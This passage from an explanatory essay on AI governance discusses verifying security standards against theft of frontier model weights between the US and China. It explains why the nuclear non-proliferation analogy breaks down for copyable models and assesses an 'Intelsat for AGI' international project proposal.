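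Verification is the hardest of these because the most capable thieves are the states themselves. The United States would not let Chinese inspectors study defences designed to keep out Chinese intelligence, and China would not let American inspectors study its defences either. Each government could instead inspect its own developers while an international body checked whether the government's inspectors were competent. Civil aviation works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators and leaves them to oversee the airlines.

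SL3 would be a realistic first minimum. The United States and China both want to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and neither would have to give up its own spying to agree to SL3. Under a shared SL4 or SL5, each would have to help make its rival's models harder for its own agencies to steal. Each may build such defences, but probably not through a treaty.

The two countries took a small step in September 2026, when they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Either country could use the channel to warn the other that somebody had stolen a dangerous model, but the channel doesn't oblige any developer to prevent the theft.

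### Where the nuclear comparison fails

On the day the June controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. People who want to limit the number of frontier developers like the comparison because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped keep the number of nuclear powers small. The treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return can get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

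Training a frontier model is fairly comparable to enriching uranium. Enrichment takes specialised equipment in large plants, and training takes tens of thousands of advanced chips in large data centres. A few companies make most of those chips, and inspectors could find the biggest data centres by their electricity use.

It fails once the model exists. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material, much as a bank keeps accounts of money:

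Missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

An inspector who counted every authorised copy of a model in the world could not tell whether an unauthorised one existed, because copying a model leaves the original in place and nothing goes missing. By contrast, a theft of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb, leaves the stock eight kilograms short.

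| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs besides the design or file | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Ordinary AI chips, which the thief can rent |
| What one theft supplies | Material for a limited number of weapons | As many copies as the thief wants |
| Undoing a theft | Police can recover the material | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
| How the requirement changes | A bomb needs about as much material as it did decades ago | Training to a given ability takes about a third as much compute each year |
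| Who holds it | Mostly governments | Companies that sell access to hundreds of millions of people |

The nuclear system can tolerate leaks of information because bomb material is scarce. Much of the basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, but nobody can build one without uranium or plutonium. Model weights have no equivalent bottleneck. Running a large model takes powerful chips, but far fewer than training it, and ordinary commercial services run on the same chips.

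A treaty could limit how many organisations train frontier models, but it couldn't limit the use of a stolen model the way controls on uranium limit the use of a stolen bomb design. Preventing theft is therefore more important at each AI developer than at a nuclear laboratory that holds only designs.

### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an international AGI project as a middle course between an American monopoly and unrestricted competition. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would lead the project and run it day to day. Other member countries would have a real say in a small number of decisions, and countries outside the project would share in the benefits.

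MacAskill argues that an international AI project in which members other than the United States influence only a few decisions would be more feasible than most, because the United States would give up relatively little control. He also argues that it would be much less likely to end in catastrophe than a purely American project. Limiting the other members' influence should also keep bureaucracy from slowing the project down.

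The project's security would depend largely on how members receive its benefits. If each government got its own copy of the weights, there would be more places to steal them from. If governments instead used the model through the project's own data centres, one well-funded team could guard it at a small number of sites. The project would still employ people from many countries, so staff vetting would depend on cooperation between their security services.

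One note in the series argues that an international project should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly the ability to automate AI research, and let companies continue to develop useful ones such as forecasting. This would limit the number of organisations that need the strongest protection without limiting the number of AI developers. It depends on being able to train a model that is good at tasks like forecasting but poor at automating AI research, and the note leaves open whether that is possible.

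Another note in the series proposes a way to start negotiations. When AI crossed an agreed capability threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is a very short time to write a treaty, and a rival could use the pause to catch up. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to develop it further.

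The plan also only partly reduces the power problem. American officials would make most of the decisions, so other members would have to trust the United States not to ignore them once the AI became powerful enough. The June order gave them a recent reason to doubt that. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. If China did the same with AGI, there would be at least two projects, each wanting to steal the other's model.
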